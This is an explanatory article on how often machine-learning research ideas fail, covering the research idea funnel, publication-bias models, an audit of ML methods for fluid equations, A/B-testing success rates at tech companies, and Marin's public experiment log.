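# How often human machine-learning research ideas fail

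## What counts as a failed research idea

The failure rate of machine-learning research ideas is the share of ideas researchers try that do not turn out as they hoped. Researchers can seldom tell from theory whether a change to a model or its training will help, so they make the change, train the model and measure the result. Often the change does nothing useful, but it is hard to say how often, because researchers usually have little reason to write up ideas that failed.

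The failure rate of human ideas matters more now that AI agents do some of the same research. An AI research agent is a language-model system that, given a question, searches the literature, forms hypotheses, plans experiments, writes and runs the training code, analyses the results and drafts a report, with little or no human help. This is roughly the job described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide to building such systems. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) points out that writing the code for a change is quick, but training a model to see whether the change helps can take days of computing or far more. An agent can therefore propose many more ideas than there is computing time to test, so it matters a lot which ones it picks. Critics think agents pick badly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes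 agents that did all the engineering but stuck with unpromising approaches.

Judging that criticism requires a human failure rate for comparison. An agent whose ideas fail four times in five looks poor if human researchers' ideas fail one time in five, but ordinary if theirs fail just as often. The human rate depends heavily on what one counts as an idea and as a failure.

### Ideas, experiments and directions

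A research idea is a specific proposed change or hypothesis that an experiment could support or count against. For example, "This way of adjusting the training speed will give a better model than the usual way" is an idea. "Find better ways to train language models" is too broad to be one, because no single experiment could count against it. It is a research direction, which consists of many related ideas and is something people pursue for weeks to years. An experiment is a single test of an idea and may involve one training run or several hundred.

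Experiments, ideas and research directions fail at different rates. A direction can succeed even if nearly every idea in it fails, because one good idea may be enough. It can also fail even though each idea in it brings a small gain. An idea can succeed on the tenth experiment after the first nine crashed. A failed experiment usually rules out only one version of an idea, with a particular model, data and settings, but the researcher may well write "tried it, doesn't work" and move on.

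A base rate is the share of all attempts of a given kind that succeed or fail, and its denominator is the set of attempts counted. A researcher with twelve failures has a failure rate of 80% if they made fifteen attempts, but 6% if they made two hundred. *Denominators Matter*, a study of medical records in Massachusetts, shows how the choice of denominator can change an estimate. The estimated share of patients with a disease depends on whether "patients" means everyone who visited in the past year or everyone who visited in the past two. The longer window enlarged the group by up to 23%, and for some diseases the estimated share changed by more than 20% depending on the denominator.

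This problem is worse for research ideas because each one belongs to many kinds at once. A proposal can be a change to a training setting, a doctoral student's idea and an idea that has already passed a small test, and each kind has its own base rate.

### The idea funnel

The idea funnel is the series of seven stages a research idea goes through on the way to common use: noted, piloted, fully run, written up, published, confirmed by others, and adopted. Fewer ideas reach each stage than the one before. An ordinary idea, such as a new learning-rate schedule, can illustrate what happens at each stage.

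Training changes a model's internal numbers, its parameters, in many small steps that reduce its error. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. If it is too high, the steps overshoot and the error can shoot up; if it is too low, training crawls. The best size also changes along the way, so researchers use a schedule, which typically raises the rate at the start and lowers it later. Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026), in *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, write a schedule as

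s(t) = α · φ(t/T)

where s(t) is the learning rate at step t and T is the total number of steps. The function φ is the shape of the schedule, a curve with values between 0 and 1. The base learning rate, α, stretches the whole curve up or down. A very common shape falls smoothly along a cosine curve. Suppose a researcher suspects that the rate should fall in two stages instead, with a pause halfway down.

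Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning models, has published his full file of research ideas, *My research idea logfile, 2016-2019* (Carlini, 2024). He added an idea only if it seemed good enough for a paper at the time. Ideas are therefore filtered before they are written down, and those a researcher dismisses within a minute leave no record.

Next comes a pilot, a small-scale test to decide whether the idea deserves more work. Our researcher trains two small models for an afternoon, one with the pause and one without. Kanke (2026) calls such a test a "minimum viable experiment" in *rTaste*, a study of research agents' judgment. Pilots can still take a lot of computing. When the AI company Hugging Face built its language model SmolLM3, its main test set-up was a 1-billion-parameter model that took eight high-end processors about a day and a half to train (*The Smol Training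 Playbook*, 2025). The final model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 240 times as much text.

If the pilot looks good, the researcher runs a full test, training a model of the size that matters for long enough and repeating the run several times with different random starting points. The researcher then compares the results with those of an existing method, called the baseline. A baseline is weak if it is outdated or its settings are poorly tuned. Here the baseline is the cosine schedule, and a fair test uses the base learning rate that works best for it.

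Then the researcher decides whether the result is worth a paper, or a paragraph in one. Reviewers accept or reject the paper. Later, another group may try the schedule with its own code and models and find the same gain. Adoption comes last, when people who don't know the author routinely use the pause in their training runs.

An idea can skip stages, as when an engineer at a company takes a training schedule straight from a pilot into a production model without publishing it. An unpublished idea may therefore be a success, which makes it hard to count failures from publications.

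### Ways for an idea to fail

Sometimes an idea seems to fail because the code was wrong. Suppose a bug leaves the learning rate at zero after the pause. The model stops improving, and the researcher concludes that pauses are harmful, even though the idea hasn't been tested. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, recalls a milder case in *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*. Chan spent a month on networks that processed sentences as trees, mostly working on implementation details rather than running experiments. Chan later came to think the idea was a poor one, but the month's work did little to reveal that.

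An idea can also fail because it has no effect, even when the code is fine. *Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024), a paper that calls for the publication of more failures, formally defines this outcome. Its null hypothesis, the default assumption that an experiment tries to overturn, is that the proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. A negative result is one that does not overturn this assumption, meaning that the method did not improve on what the researcher compared it with.

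The definition is useful, but failing to overturn an assumption does not show that the assumption is true. If chance variation between training runs is larger than the gain the researcher hopes for, two runs per schedule will probably give a negative result whether or not the pause helps. Karl and colleagues acknowledge that a negative result may come from poor tuning, an unsuitable test problem or faulty code. They reply that positive results have the same weakness, since a lucky setting or a convenient choice of data can also produce a gain. That seems right, so neither kind of result can be trusted without examining the experiment.

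They also separate new methods that don't outperform existing ones from established methods that turn out worse than expected. Chan's project on Bayesian neural networks, which are models that also estimate their own uncertainty, failed after several months. A colleague later found that many of the published algorithms, including the one Chan had used, often failed on four-dimensional toy problems. Chan's plan failed mostly because it relied on someone else's idea that didn't work well.

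Whether an idea counts as failed also depends on the threshold the researcher sets for success. In Kanke's study, four of the agent set-ups tested the hypothesis that a language model's own prediction errors damage the text it generates more than random errors of equal size do. Reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis. Three of the set-ups met their threshold, which was set in advance at a difference of 5 percentage points. The fourth formally failed because it didn't reach its threshold of 8 points.

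Whether an idea counts as failed can also depend on the measure. Hugging Face compared the cosine learning-rate schedule with one that holds the rate constant for most of training and then drops it sharply. Final scores were about the same, which is a negative result by the definition above. The team adopted the new schedule anyway because, unlike cosine, it lets them extend a training run without starting again. Marin, an open project that trains language models, tested the same two schedules, and its *Selected Experiment Reports* record that cosine was best and that the alternative "isn't terrible".

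A gain can also vanish against a strong baseline. Our researcher might try the pause with ten base learning rates, keep the best, and compare it with a cosine schedule at whatever rate an older paper used. The pause then wins because it had ten tries. This mistake is easy to make with schedules. Naganuma and colleagues found that the base learning rate mattered far more than the schedule's shape, except that a constant rate did worse throughout. To compare shapes fairly, they tried each one with 16 base rates.

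In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) tested an idea closely related to the schedule idea. Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step, and the proposal was to weaken it as the learning rate falls. With the same settings for both methods, the proposal beat ordinary weight decay by 0.035 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. When Xin tuned both with equal care, the lead fell to 0.0026, so more than nine tenths of the original gain came from a badly tuned baseline. The rest seems to be real, since all four repeat comparisons favoured the new method.

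Gains can also disappear with scale, since a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Hugging Face drops a change that hurts a small model, but it tests a change that helps one for longer before accepting it. This rule is sensible when computing is expensive, but it doesn't cover gains too small to notice. In Xin's experiments, the share of the original gap that survived tuning grew from about 10% to 21% as model size increased eightfold. That trend rests on three model sizes, all tiny by commercial standards. If it holds, a researcher who dropped the idea after a pilot on the smallest model would have lost something that large models could use.

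Some ideas work and still produce no paper. Carlini built a detector for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. It did better than the best defences of the time, but Carlini never published it because it did not seem good enough, and now thinks that judgment was probably wrong. Chan dropped a project after reviewers rejected the paper for lacking a study with human participants. Neither decision is much evidence about whether the underlying idea was true.

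Finally, an idea may be correct and published but never used. The pause might help a little, and other groups might confirm it, but everyone keeps using cosine because the gain is not worth the trouble of changing. Hugging Face describes a similar habit in the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes. Nearly all the large language models in its survey used AdamW. One member of the team attributes this to laziness. A more charitable explanation is that testing a replacement over a very long training run is expensive and could go wrong.

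Ideas that a researcher never tried are harder to classify. Carlini wondered whether one could train a network to misread a few chosen inputs while behaving normally on everything else. In 2017 Carlini decided the question was probably not interesting, and other researchers published the idea that same year. The idea therefore counts as one that went nowhere in Carlini's file, even though it was a success in the history of the field.

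### One year, two failure rates

Suppose a researcher notes 100 ideas in a year and pilots 40 of them. Half of the pilots look hopeless, so she runs the other 20 ideas in full, and 12 of those beat the baseline. She writes up 8, and 5 are published. One of the five eventually becomes common practice. Each row of this table gives a correct failure rate for her ideas, under a different definition of failure.

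| What she counts as failure | Denominator | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain over the baseline | 20 ideas fully run | 8 | 40% |
| No gain over the baseline | 40 ideas piloted | 28 | 70% |
| Not published | 40 ideas piloted | 35 | 88% |
| Not published | 100 ideas noted | 95 | 95% |
| Not adopted | 100 ideas noted | 99 | 99% |

The 40% and 95% failure rates count different sets of ideas and define success differently. The 40% figure covers only the ideas she ran in full, and counts an idea as a success if it beat a baseline. The 95% figure covers every idea in her notes, including 60 she never tested, and counts an idea as a success only if it was published. Counting untested ideas as failures is defensible if the question is how many of her ideas lead to a publication, but it makes little sense if the question is how often her experiments succeed. The second question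 is closer to what people want to know when they ask whether a researcher, or an agent, has good judgment.

Counting other units would give different failure rates. If the 100 ideas belonged to three research directions and two of those led to a paper, her failure rate would be one in three. If she counted every training run, including those that crashed or used bad settings, her rate might be higher than any in the table.

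The number of failures also depends on when the ideas are counted. Some of a year's ideas will still be unresolved in December, and a strict count would record them as failures. Carlini ended the published file at the end of 2019 and wrote the verdicts in January 2024, so that even the newest ideas had had four years to produce results.

Her published papers contain five ideas, and all five worked. Estimating her success rate from those papers would be survivorship bias, the error of judging all attempts by the ones that survived long enough to be seen.

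## How selective publication hides failed ideas

A whole field's papers, like one researcher's, give an inflated success rate. This is because researchers and journals tend to publish positive results more often than negative ones, which is called publication bias. A short calculation shows how large the error can be, even if everyone is honest.

### A model of selective publication

The model has five parameters. Let p be the share of ideas that work, meaning they would beat the baseline in a perfect comparison. Let s be the chance that an idea that works passes a real test, and a the chance that an idea that doesn't work passes. Let q1 be the chance that a positive result appears in a published paper, and q0 the chance that a negative result does.

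Some positive results come from ideas that work (ps), and the rest come from useless ideas that got lucky ((1 − p)a). The share of all tests that come out positive is therefore

P = ps + (1 − p)a

and the share of published papers that report a positive result is

q1P / (q1P + q0(1 − P))

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 10%, s is 80%, a is 2.5%, q1 is 60% and q0 is 1%. The value of a is 2.5% because statisticians commonly accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference where there is none, and half of those errors make the new method look better.

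In a hypothetical field, researchers test 10,000 ideas, of which 1,000 work and 9,000 are useless. The tests detect 800 of the ideas that work, and 225 of the useless ones pass by luck. That makes 1,025 positive results and 8,975 negative ones. The researchers publish 60% of the positive results, which gives 615 papers, and 1% of the negative results, which gives about 90. About 87% of the papers therefore report positive results, although 90% of the ideas don't work.

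Some of the positive results are also wrong. The false positive risk, which is the probability that a result declared a success reflects no real improvement, is 225 out of 1,025 here, or 22%. It is much higher than 2.5% because the 2.5% is the share of useless ideas that produce positive results, and useless ideas are nine times as common as good ones.

The calculation assumes one test per idea, but researchers sometimes test many versions of the same idea. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu et al., 2019) describes a practice jokingly called "grad student descent", in which students change a model by trial and error until its score improves, and then come up with an explanation. If a team tries ten independent versions of a useless idea, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%. If every team did this with every idea, nearly all the good ideas would pass, but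 about two thirds of the positive results would be false. Real versions of an idea share code and data, so they aren't independent, and the increase in false positives is probably smaller.

False positives and unpublished failures are separate problems, and a field can have much more of one than the other. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are actually true. Its rough estimate for psychology is 56 percentage points, because about 92% of published hypotheses appear successful and only about 36% of findings held up in replication studies. In the worked example the gap is 19 points, since 87% of the papers are positive and 68% are about ideas that work. The thousands of failures missing from that literature don't affect the gap, because both of its terms count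 only published work. For the same reason, retests of published methods can expose false positives but can't show how many ideas failed before publication.

### Why papers alone don't reveal the failure rate

One might hope to run the calculation backwards, starting from the share of positive papers and solving for p. If F is the share of papers that are positive, the formula above becomes

F / (1 − F) = (q1/q0) × P / (1 − P)

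Only the ratio of q1 to q0 matters. The answer depends heavily on this ratio, but nobody knows it for machine learning. With s and a unchanged, the table shows what would produce the same literature, with 87% positive papers, at different ratios.

| Chance of publication for a positive result, relative to a negative one | Share of ideas that work | Share of positive results that are false |
|---|---|---|
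| 3 times as high | 87% | 0.5% |
| 10 times as high | 49% | 3% |
| 60 times as high | 10% | 22% |
| 200 times as high | 1% | 75% |

A reader who counted positive and negative papers could not tell these four fields apart, even though nearly all ideas work in one and almost none work in another. The real uncertainty is even larger because s and a are also unknown.

Outside machine learning, researchers with a full list of studies have sometimes measured how much more often strong results are published than null results, which show no effect. The news site ZME Science reports that a Stanford team followed up 221 social-science studies from 2002 to 2012. Roughly 60% of the studies with strong results had led to a publication, compared with 20% of those with null results, a ratio of about 3. Journals were responsible for only a small part of the difference, since the researchers had never written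 up 65% of the null results.

That ratio comes from social-science experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, as Lee (2026) notes in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, so it shouldn't be used to conclude that 87% of machine-learning ideas work. Someone who has won a grant and run a survey has a good reason to publish a paper about it, while someone who drops a learning-rate schedule after an afternoon's pilot has almost none. The ratio for machine-learning ideas is therefore probably much higher than 3, but this difference in incentives isn't enough to determine whether it is 30 or 300.

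Published results sometimes contain clues about the unpublished ones. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, looked at models that distinguish patients with a brain disorder from healthy people. Studies of these models tend to report lower accuracy when they use more data, which is suspicious because more data shouldn't make a properly trained model worse. Their explanation is that accuracy measured on a small sample is noisy and teams publish only when it is high enough, so the small studies that get published are mostly those that scored high by luck.

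They write the accuracy that a team measures with n samples as

y = A + αn^β + w

where A is the accuracy that models would approach with unlimited data. Both α and β are negative, so αn^β is a shortfall that shrinks as n grows, and the sum A + αn^β rises towards A. The last term, w, combines random noise with the inflation that comes from tuning a model on its own test data, and both shrink as n grows. A team publishes only if y is above some threshold. By fitting this model to the published accuracies, Saidi and colleagues estimated A for brain-scan studies at 88% for Alzheimer's disease, 73% for schizophrenia and 87% for autism.

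They then compared these estimates with large studies that weren't in their data, which reported 91%, 80% and 75%. The first two results fall within the estimates' margins of error, but the third, for autism, is well below its margin, so even the corrected figure may have been too optimistic. The method can help show how well a kind of model really performs, but it needs strong assumptions about the shape of the curve and doesn't estimate how many ideas researchers tried and dropped.

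### Lucky researchers

Selection also affects which people seem to have good judgment. Research taste is skill at choosing which problems, ideas and experiments are worth the effort, and the usual evidence for it is a record of successes. Suppose 1,000 researchers each try ten ideas, and every idea has a 10% chance of success no matter who tries it. On average they get one success each, but about 349 get none and about 13 get four or more.

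Those 13 people have no special skill in this example, but they look at least four times as good as the average, and students will want to know how they choose their problems. If each of them makes ten more bets, they will average one hit, and there is only about a 15% chance that any of them will reach four again.

Some researchers are probably better than others. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 have taste and succeed 20% of the time, while the other 950 still succeed 10% of the time. In ten bets, about 6 of the 50 will get four or more hits, but so will about 12 of the 950. A researcher with four or more hits is much more likely to have taste than a random colleague, but the odds are still two to one against it. If she gets four or more again in her next ten bets, the chance that she has taste rises to about 82%.

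Even a researcher's repeated success is hard to interpret, since success brings money, computing time and good collaborators, which make the next success more likely. Outsiders also rarely know how many ideas the researcher tried.

Selective publication matters when people compare AI research agents with well-known scientists. They choose the scientists after seeing their results, so if they count every run of the agent, they are comparing a complete record with a selected one.

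### An audit of machine learning for fluid equations

Research on solving partial differential equations with machine learning has been checked unusually thoroughly. These equations describe how quantities such as the speed and pressure of a fluid change across space and time. Engineers solve them approximately with standard numerical methods, which can be made faster by accepting less accuracy. Many researchers have tried to train neural networks that give a good enough answer in less time.

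In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) tried to find every article comparing the speed of machine learning with that of a standard method for solving a fluid-related equation. Of the 82 they found, 76 (93%) reported that machine learning beat the standard method, 4 reported that it did worse, and 2 reported similar or mixed results.

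They then checked whether the 76 successes came from fair comparisons. The two methods had to have either equal accuracy or equal running time, because otherwise a slow, precise solver is compared with a fast, rough one. The standard method also had to be efficient for the problem. By these rules, 60 of the 76 articles (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 seemed fair, and 2 were doubtful. The articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

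A weak baseline doesn't prove that a method is useless, so McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The standard method did better in seven. One neural network that had been reported as 12 times faster was at least 35 times slower. Another method still had an advantage, but it shrank from up to 1,000 times to 7 times.

In the model, weak baselines increase a, the chance that a useless idea passes. If a rose from 2.5% to 20% in the worked example and nothing else changed, 69% of the positive results would be false. The share of positive papers would also rise, from 87% to about 95%, so worse testing would make the field look more successful.

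McGreivy and Hakim also looked for signs that authors had left out negative results. They checked 400 articles that cite a prominent paper in the area and found 232 whose abstracts described results as good or bad. Of these, 220 reported only positive results, 12 reported mixed results, and none reported only negative results.

They also examined physics-informed neural networks, a popular way of solving these equations that is known to be much slower than standard methods. They collected 60 articles whose authors had used such networks and had also run a standard solver to check their accuracy, and so must have noticed the difference in speed. Only 5 of the 60 (8%) mentioned it in the abstract, whereas 61 of the 76 articles claiming an advantage (80%) mentioned that advantage there.

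That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the 76 articles were included in the review for comparing speeds, while the 60 slow-network articles didn't have to meet that condition. Of the 7 slow-network articles that compared speeds anywhere in the text, 5 did so in the abstract, which is close to the rate in the other group. The more convincing finding is that the other 53 never compared speeds, even though their authors had what they needed to do so. Some may have thought speed was irrelevant, but many of these articles were about making the networks faster.

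The judgments about baselines also depend on the auditors' expertise. McGreivy and Hakim wrote to the articles' authors and received 15 replies, six of which disagreed with them. They changed six of their verdicts on the 76 articles as a result. They acknowledge that their evidence of unreported failures is not proof, and that other areas may differ. They blame the weak baselines partly on machine-learning researchers' unfamiliarity with numerical methods. That problem should be smaller when researchers compare one neural network with another, although Xin's work on weight decay shows that a badly tuned baseline can mislead there too.

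### Positive results in other fields

Other sciences, like machine learning, publish mostly successes. Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, examined 2,434 papers from all disciplines that said they had tested a hypothesis, and found that 84% reported full or partial support for it. The share ranged from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. The odds of a positive result were about twice as high in computer science as in space science, but the sample was too small to rule out equal odds.

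Fanelli explains that a field may have more positive papers because more of its hypotheses are true (p), because its tests are less rigorous (a) or better at detecting real effects (s), or because its researchers leave more negative results unpublished (the ratio of q1 to q0). The counts can't separate these explanations, so they don't reliably rank fields by bias or by the quality of their ideas.

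A later and larger study by Fanelli, *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries*, covered more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007. De Winter and Dodou (2015), in *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades*, report that the share of papers with positive results rose from 70% to 86% over that period, but the absolute number of negative results didn't fall. They also note that Fanelli classified the papers alone, knowing which field each came from, and did the recent papers before the older ones.

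Their own search of abstracts from 1990 to 2013 gave less clear results. Results just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance became about ten times as common, while results just outside it became less than four times as common, as would be expected if researchers increasingly pushed their results past the threshold. But the expression "p > 0.05", which signals a non-significant result, spread faster than "p < 0.05", so whether negative results are disappearing seems to depend on how one searches for them.

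In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. They trained a classifier to recognise null claims, which state that there is no effect, relationship or difference, and applied it to every sentence of the abstracts. On average, 74% of the medical papers and 77% of the social-science papers had no null claim in their abstracts. These figures aren't directly comparable with Fanelli's, because an abstract can lack a null claim without reporting a success.

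The share of papers without null claims had been falling, perhaps because of reforms that followed failed replications in several fields. It rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and more so in medicine, where more papers involve AI. Bao and colleagues conclude that language models are suppressing null claims. They also asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses, and every model proposed null hypotheses less often than human scientists do.

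This makes their explanation plausible, but the timing alone doesn't establish it. It is also unclear what is being lost. When a chatbot tightens an abstract by cutting the sentence about what didn't work, the finding may still be in the paper, but the loss is more serious if scientists stop testing or submitting null hypotheses. The analysis doesn't cover machine-learning papers, though their authors use the same chatbots.

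### Whether negative results deserve publication

There is a good case for some filtering. Borji (2017), in *Negative Results in Computer Vision*, distinguishes a negative result from no result, which is what an incomplete or faulty experiment produces, such as one with too few participants or bad measurements. Even a real negative result can be uninteresting, Borji adds, such as the finding that a network fails to learn when trained for 10 passes through the data instead of 100. Borji also reports the "cluttered office" objection, that in an office full of papers it is hard to tell the good ones from the bad.

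In the model, how much researchers learn from a negative result depends on the quality of the test. Before any test, an idea in the worked example has a 10% chance of working. That chance drops to about 2% if the idea fails a careful test that detects 80% of working ideas, but only to about 7% if it fails a sloppy test that detects 30%. A negative result from a sloppy test is usually correct, because most ideas don't work, but other researchers learn little from it.

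Gencoglu and colleagues agree that a negative result may only reflect a poor implementation, but they see this as a reason to publish it, because someone else might implement the idea properly and find that it works. They also think that hiding failures makes it harder to understand why the successes succeeded, and pushes researchers towards small changes to established methods. Karl and colleagues add that many groups waste computing time on ideas that others have already found not to work. In the worked example, anyone choosing an idea from the 8,975 unpublished or barely published negatives would have no easy way to know that it had already failed.

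Lee defends the old practice of leaving failures unpublished on different grounds, arguing that it made sense when finding a record of someone else's failure took longer than repeating the experiment. Lee argues that language models have reversed this because they can search a huge number of records quickly. Lee seems right about the speed of searching but presents no experiments, and a model that retrieves thousands of badly documented failures could mislead researchers as easily as help them.

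Hardly anyone in this debate wants to publish everything. Lee would almost always publish a null result from a sound experiment, but would publish a flawed experiment only if the mistake is common enough that others need a warning. Karl and colleagues want most papers to keep reporting positive results. They suggest that a paper about a failed new method should be surprising and should try to explain the failure. There is usually little point in writing up a failure that was obvious in advance.

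Karl et al. and Gencoglu et al. propose that reviewers judge a study's question and design before seeing its results. Preregistration is similar in that researchers commit to a plan in advance. Early review would reduce publication bias among the studies that go through it, but it wouldn't capture the many ideas that researchers abandon after a quick pilot.

Researchers could measure how often their ideas fail without writing a paper about each one. They could add two sentences to a successful paper saying how many ideas the team tried, how far it took each one and how many beat the baseline. Readers would learn little about why any particular idea failed, but they could calculate a failure rate.

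## Records that include every attempt

Few machine-learning papers report how many ideas the team tried, but some organisations routinely record every test. Large internet companies do this when they test product changes on live users. Marin, the open project whose learning-rate test was described earlier, publishes its language-model experiments. Two machine-learning workshops accepted papers before any results existed, so the results couldn't affect which papers got in.

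Someone who can see every test knows P, the share that come out positive, and can solve the earlier formula for p, the share of ideas that work:

p = (P − a) / (s − a)

When a record includes every attempt, the chances of publication no longer matter. The chance that a working idea passes the test (s) and the chance that a useless one passes (a) still matter, but whoever designs the test has some control over both.

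### How a live product test works

Suppose engineers at a search engine want to test a new formula for ranking results. They run an A/B test, in which software randomly splits users into a control group that gets the old ranking and a treatment group that gets the new one. The test covers both groups over the same period because a holiday or a big news story could hide the formula's effect if the engineers compared this week with last week. Since chance decides who sees which ranking, the engineers can conclude that the new ranking caused any difference too large to be luck. Kohavi, Crook and colleagues (2009), in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft*, note that drug trials rely on randomisation for the same reason.

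The engineers also need a measure of success, such as revenue per search or how often people find what they want. They usually call it the Overall Evaluation Criterion, and an idea succeeds if it improves this measure by more than chance usually would.

Small improvements require a lot of users. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a rule of thumb for the number needed in each group:

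n = 16σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest improvement worth detecting and σ² is the variance of the measure across users. With this many users, a real improvement of size δ has an 80% chance of passing the test. For example, if 3.7% of a shop's visitors buy something, detecting a rise to 4.07% takes about 41,600 visitors per group. Detecting a rise half as large takes four times as many.

A large company can therefore measure improvements that a machine-learning researcher with three training runs per method would miss. Such small improvements can also be valuable to the company. Kohavi (2024) calculates in *The Imperfections of A/B Testing* that a 0.2% gain in revenue at Microsoft's search engine Bing is worth about $12 million a year.

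### Success rates in live tests

Kohavi, who ran Microsoft's experimentation team and later worked on search at Airbnb, worked with Deng and Vermeer to collect success rates from several companies. Any change that wasn't a success counts as a failure here, including changes that made no measurable difference.

| Company or source | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 67% |
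| Avinash Kaushik, a writer on web analytics | 20% | 80% |
| Bing | 15% | 85% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 10% each | 90% each |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 92% |

The median is 10%. Many of the failures do harm. At Microsoft, about a third of the ideas helped, a third had no clear effect and a third made things worse.

Kohavi and colleagues treat the figures as ballpark estimates because the companies may count successes differently and nobody knows the true rates. Kaushik's 20% comes from a remark that people are wrong about what customers want 80% of the time, which sounds more like a rule of thumb than a count. Most companies accept the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, but Airbnb's search team accepted only 1% and repeated tests that came close. A stricter threshold gives fewer successes from the same ideas, so the gap between Airbnb's 8% and the 10% in the row above probably means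 nothing.

The rates are supposed to be each organisation's best estimate of how many ideas truly helped. The share of tests that came out positive, which Kohavi and Chen call the "win" rate, is slightly different. The formula for p converts one into the other. If s is 80% and a is 2.5%, a win rate of 10% means that 9.7% of the ideas work, because the false wins roughly balance the real improvements that the tests missed. If the tests have too few users and s is only 20%, the same win rate means that 43% of the ideas work. Companies with millions of users should be much closer to the first case. But Kohavi says even they never have enough users, so some of the recorded failures are probably improvements too small to detect.

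Evidence from outside these companies is similar. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* analysed 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform and estimated that about 70% of the effects measured were truly zero. The other 30% include both helpful and harmful changes. If the two were equally common, about 15% of all the effects would be improvements, the same as Bing's rate.

Success stories give a very different impression of product testing than complete records do. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a case study from GuessTheTest, a website that shares "money-making" A/B tests. In it, 12 of 75 visitors to a redesigned page took the desired action, compared with 3 of 82 visitors to the original, an apparent 337% increase in the rate. They calculate that a test this small had a 3% chance of detecting a 10% improvement. Even if a third of ideas worked, as at Microsoft, 63% of the wins from such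 weak tests would be false. They had never seen a gain anywhere near 337% in tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking.com, Amazon and Microsoft.

### How close product ideas are to research ideas

Some of these tests are of machine-learning ideas. Kohavi says in *Online Controlled Experiments* that companies use A/B tests for recommendation systems and relevance algorithms as well as for visible changes to a page. The Bing and Airbnb search rows are the most relevant, since ranking results is the main job of a search product. Google Ads and Netflix also depend heavily on ranking, but no row covers ranking algorithms alone. For example, Bing's most successful experiment, which raised revenue by 12%, only gave ads longer titles.

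Ideas succeed less often at Bing than at Microsoft as a whole, probably because so much work had already gone into the search engine. Bing reported in a blog post that fewer than a third of ideas improve the measure they target, and that the share is lower in a product that is already well optimised. Each success becomes part of the version the next idea has to beat, and the easy improvements tend to come first. According to Kohavi, Bing raised revenue per search by about 20% a year by testing thousands of ideas and launching a small share of them. A product can therefore improve quickly even when nearly all the ideas for it fail. The same should be true of a training recipe that many researchers have already tuned, where a high failure rate may reflect a strong baseline rather than poor ideas.

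These success rates cover only ideas that reached a live test, so they don't show that 10% of all the ideas people have are good. An idea normally reaches a live test only after someone has chosen it over others and engineers have built it. Kohavi says that practically every idea behind these rates had been through such a selection. A ranking change has usually also done well offline, on stored searches, before any user sees it. The rates therefore start at the full-test stage of the idea funnel. If a team dropped half its ideas before that stage, and all of those would have failed, a 10% success rate in live tests would mean that 5% of its original ideas succeeded.

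The rates also count experiments rather than ideas, a distinction Kohavi and Chen make. If each test had an independent 10% chance of success, an idea tested five times would have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once, even though 90% of tests failed. The true figure would be lower because versions of an idea aren't independent and some later successes would be luck.

Companies also judge success differently from researchers. A new ranking model may predict clicks more accurately, which would be enough for a respectable paper, without changing users' behaviour. The company would record a failure even though the machine-learning idea worked.

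### Marin's experiment log

Marin tests ideas that are much closer to ordinary machine-learning research. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, describe it as an "open lab" that shares its experiments and training logs along with its finished models. Marin's *Experiments* defines an experiment as a unit of inquiry with a particular hypothesis or goal. Each experiment gets an issue, which is a numbered public discussion page, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The name of the experiment's code file includes that number, so the issue normally exists before the code is ready to run. When the experiment runs, the software saves a record of its steps that links to the training curves.

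This procedure makes it harder to forget a failure, but it is looser than preregistration. Nobody has to approve the plan, its author can edit the issue later, and a researcher can try something informally before opening an issue.

Marin also publishes a list of selected experiments, 16 of which have a stated conclusion. Counting failures requires separating attempted improvements from choices between options. An attempted improvement can fail because the lab can keep its existing method. But Marin had to use some tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces for the model, so one of the candidates was bound to win.

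In the tally below, an experiment counts as a bet if it tested a specific change that Marin could have done without. A bet succeeded if the conclusion reports a benefit without a serious drawback, failed if it reports no worthwhile gain, and was mixed otherwise.

| Type of experiment | Outcome | Number | What Marin tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | Succeeded | 3 | A penalty that stops output scores from exploding late in training; a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time; a text-quality filter trained on Stack Exchange |
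| Bet | Mixed | 3 | The same penalty as a default setting; 8-bit arithmetic; recomputing values to save memory |
| Bet | Failed | 5 | A method for carrying settings from small models to large ones; reformatted text from Wikipedia, arXiv and Stack Exchange (three experiments); a mixture of text formats |
| Choice | Not applicable | 4 | Tokenizer; learning-rate schedule; ways of extracting text from web pages; better data repeated more often or worse data repeated less |
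| Measurement | Not applicable | 1 | Whether the best optimiser settings stay the same across set-ups |

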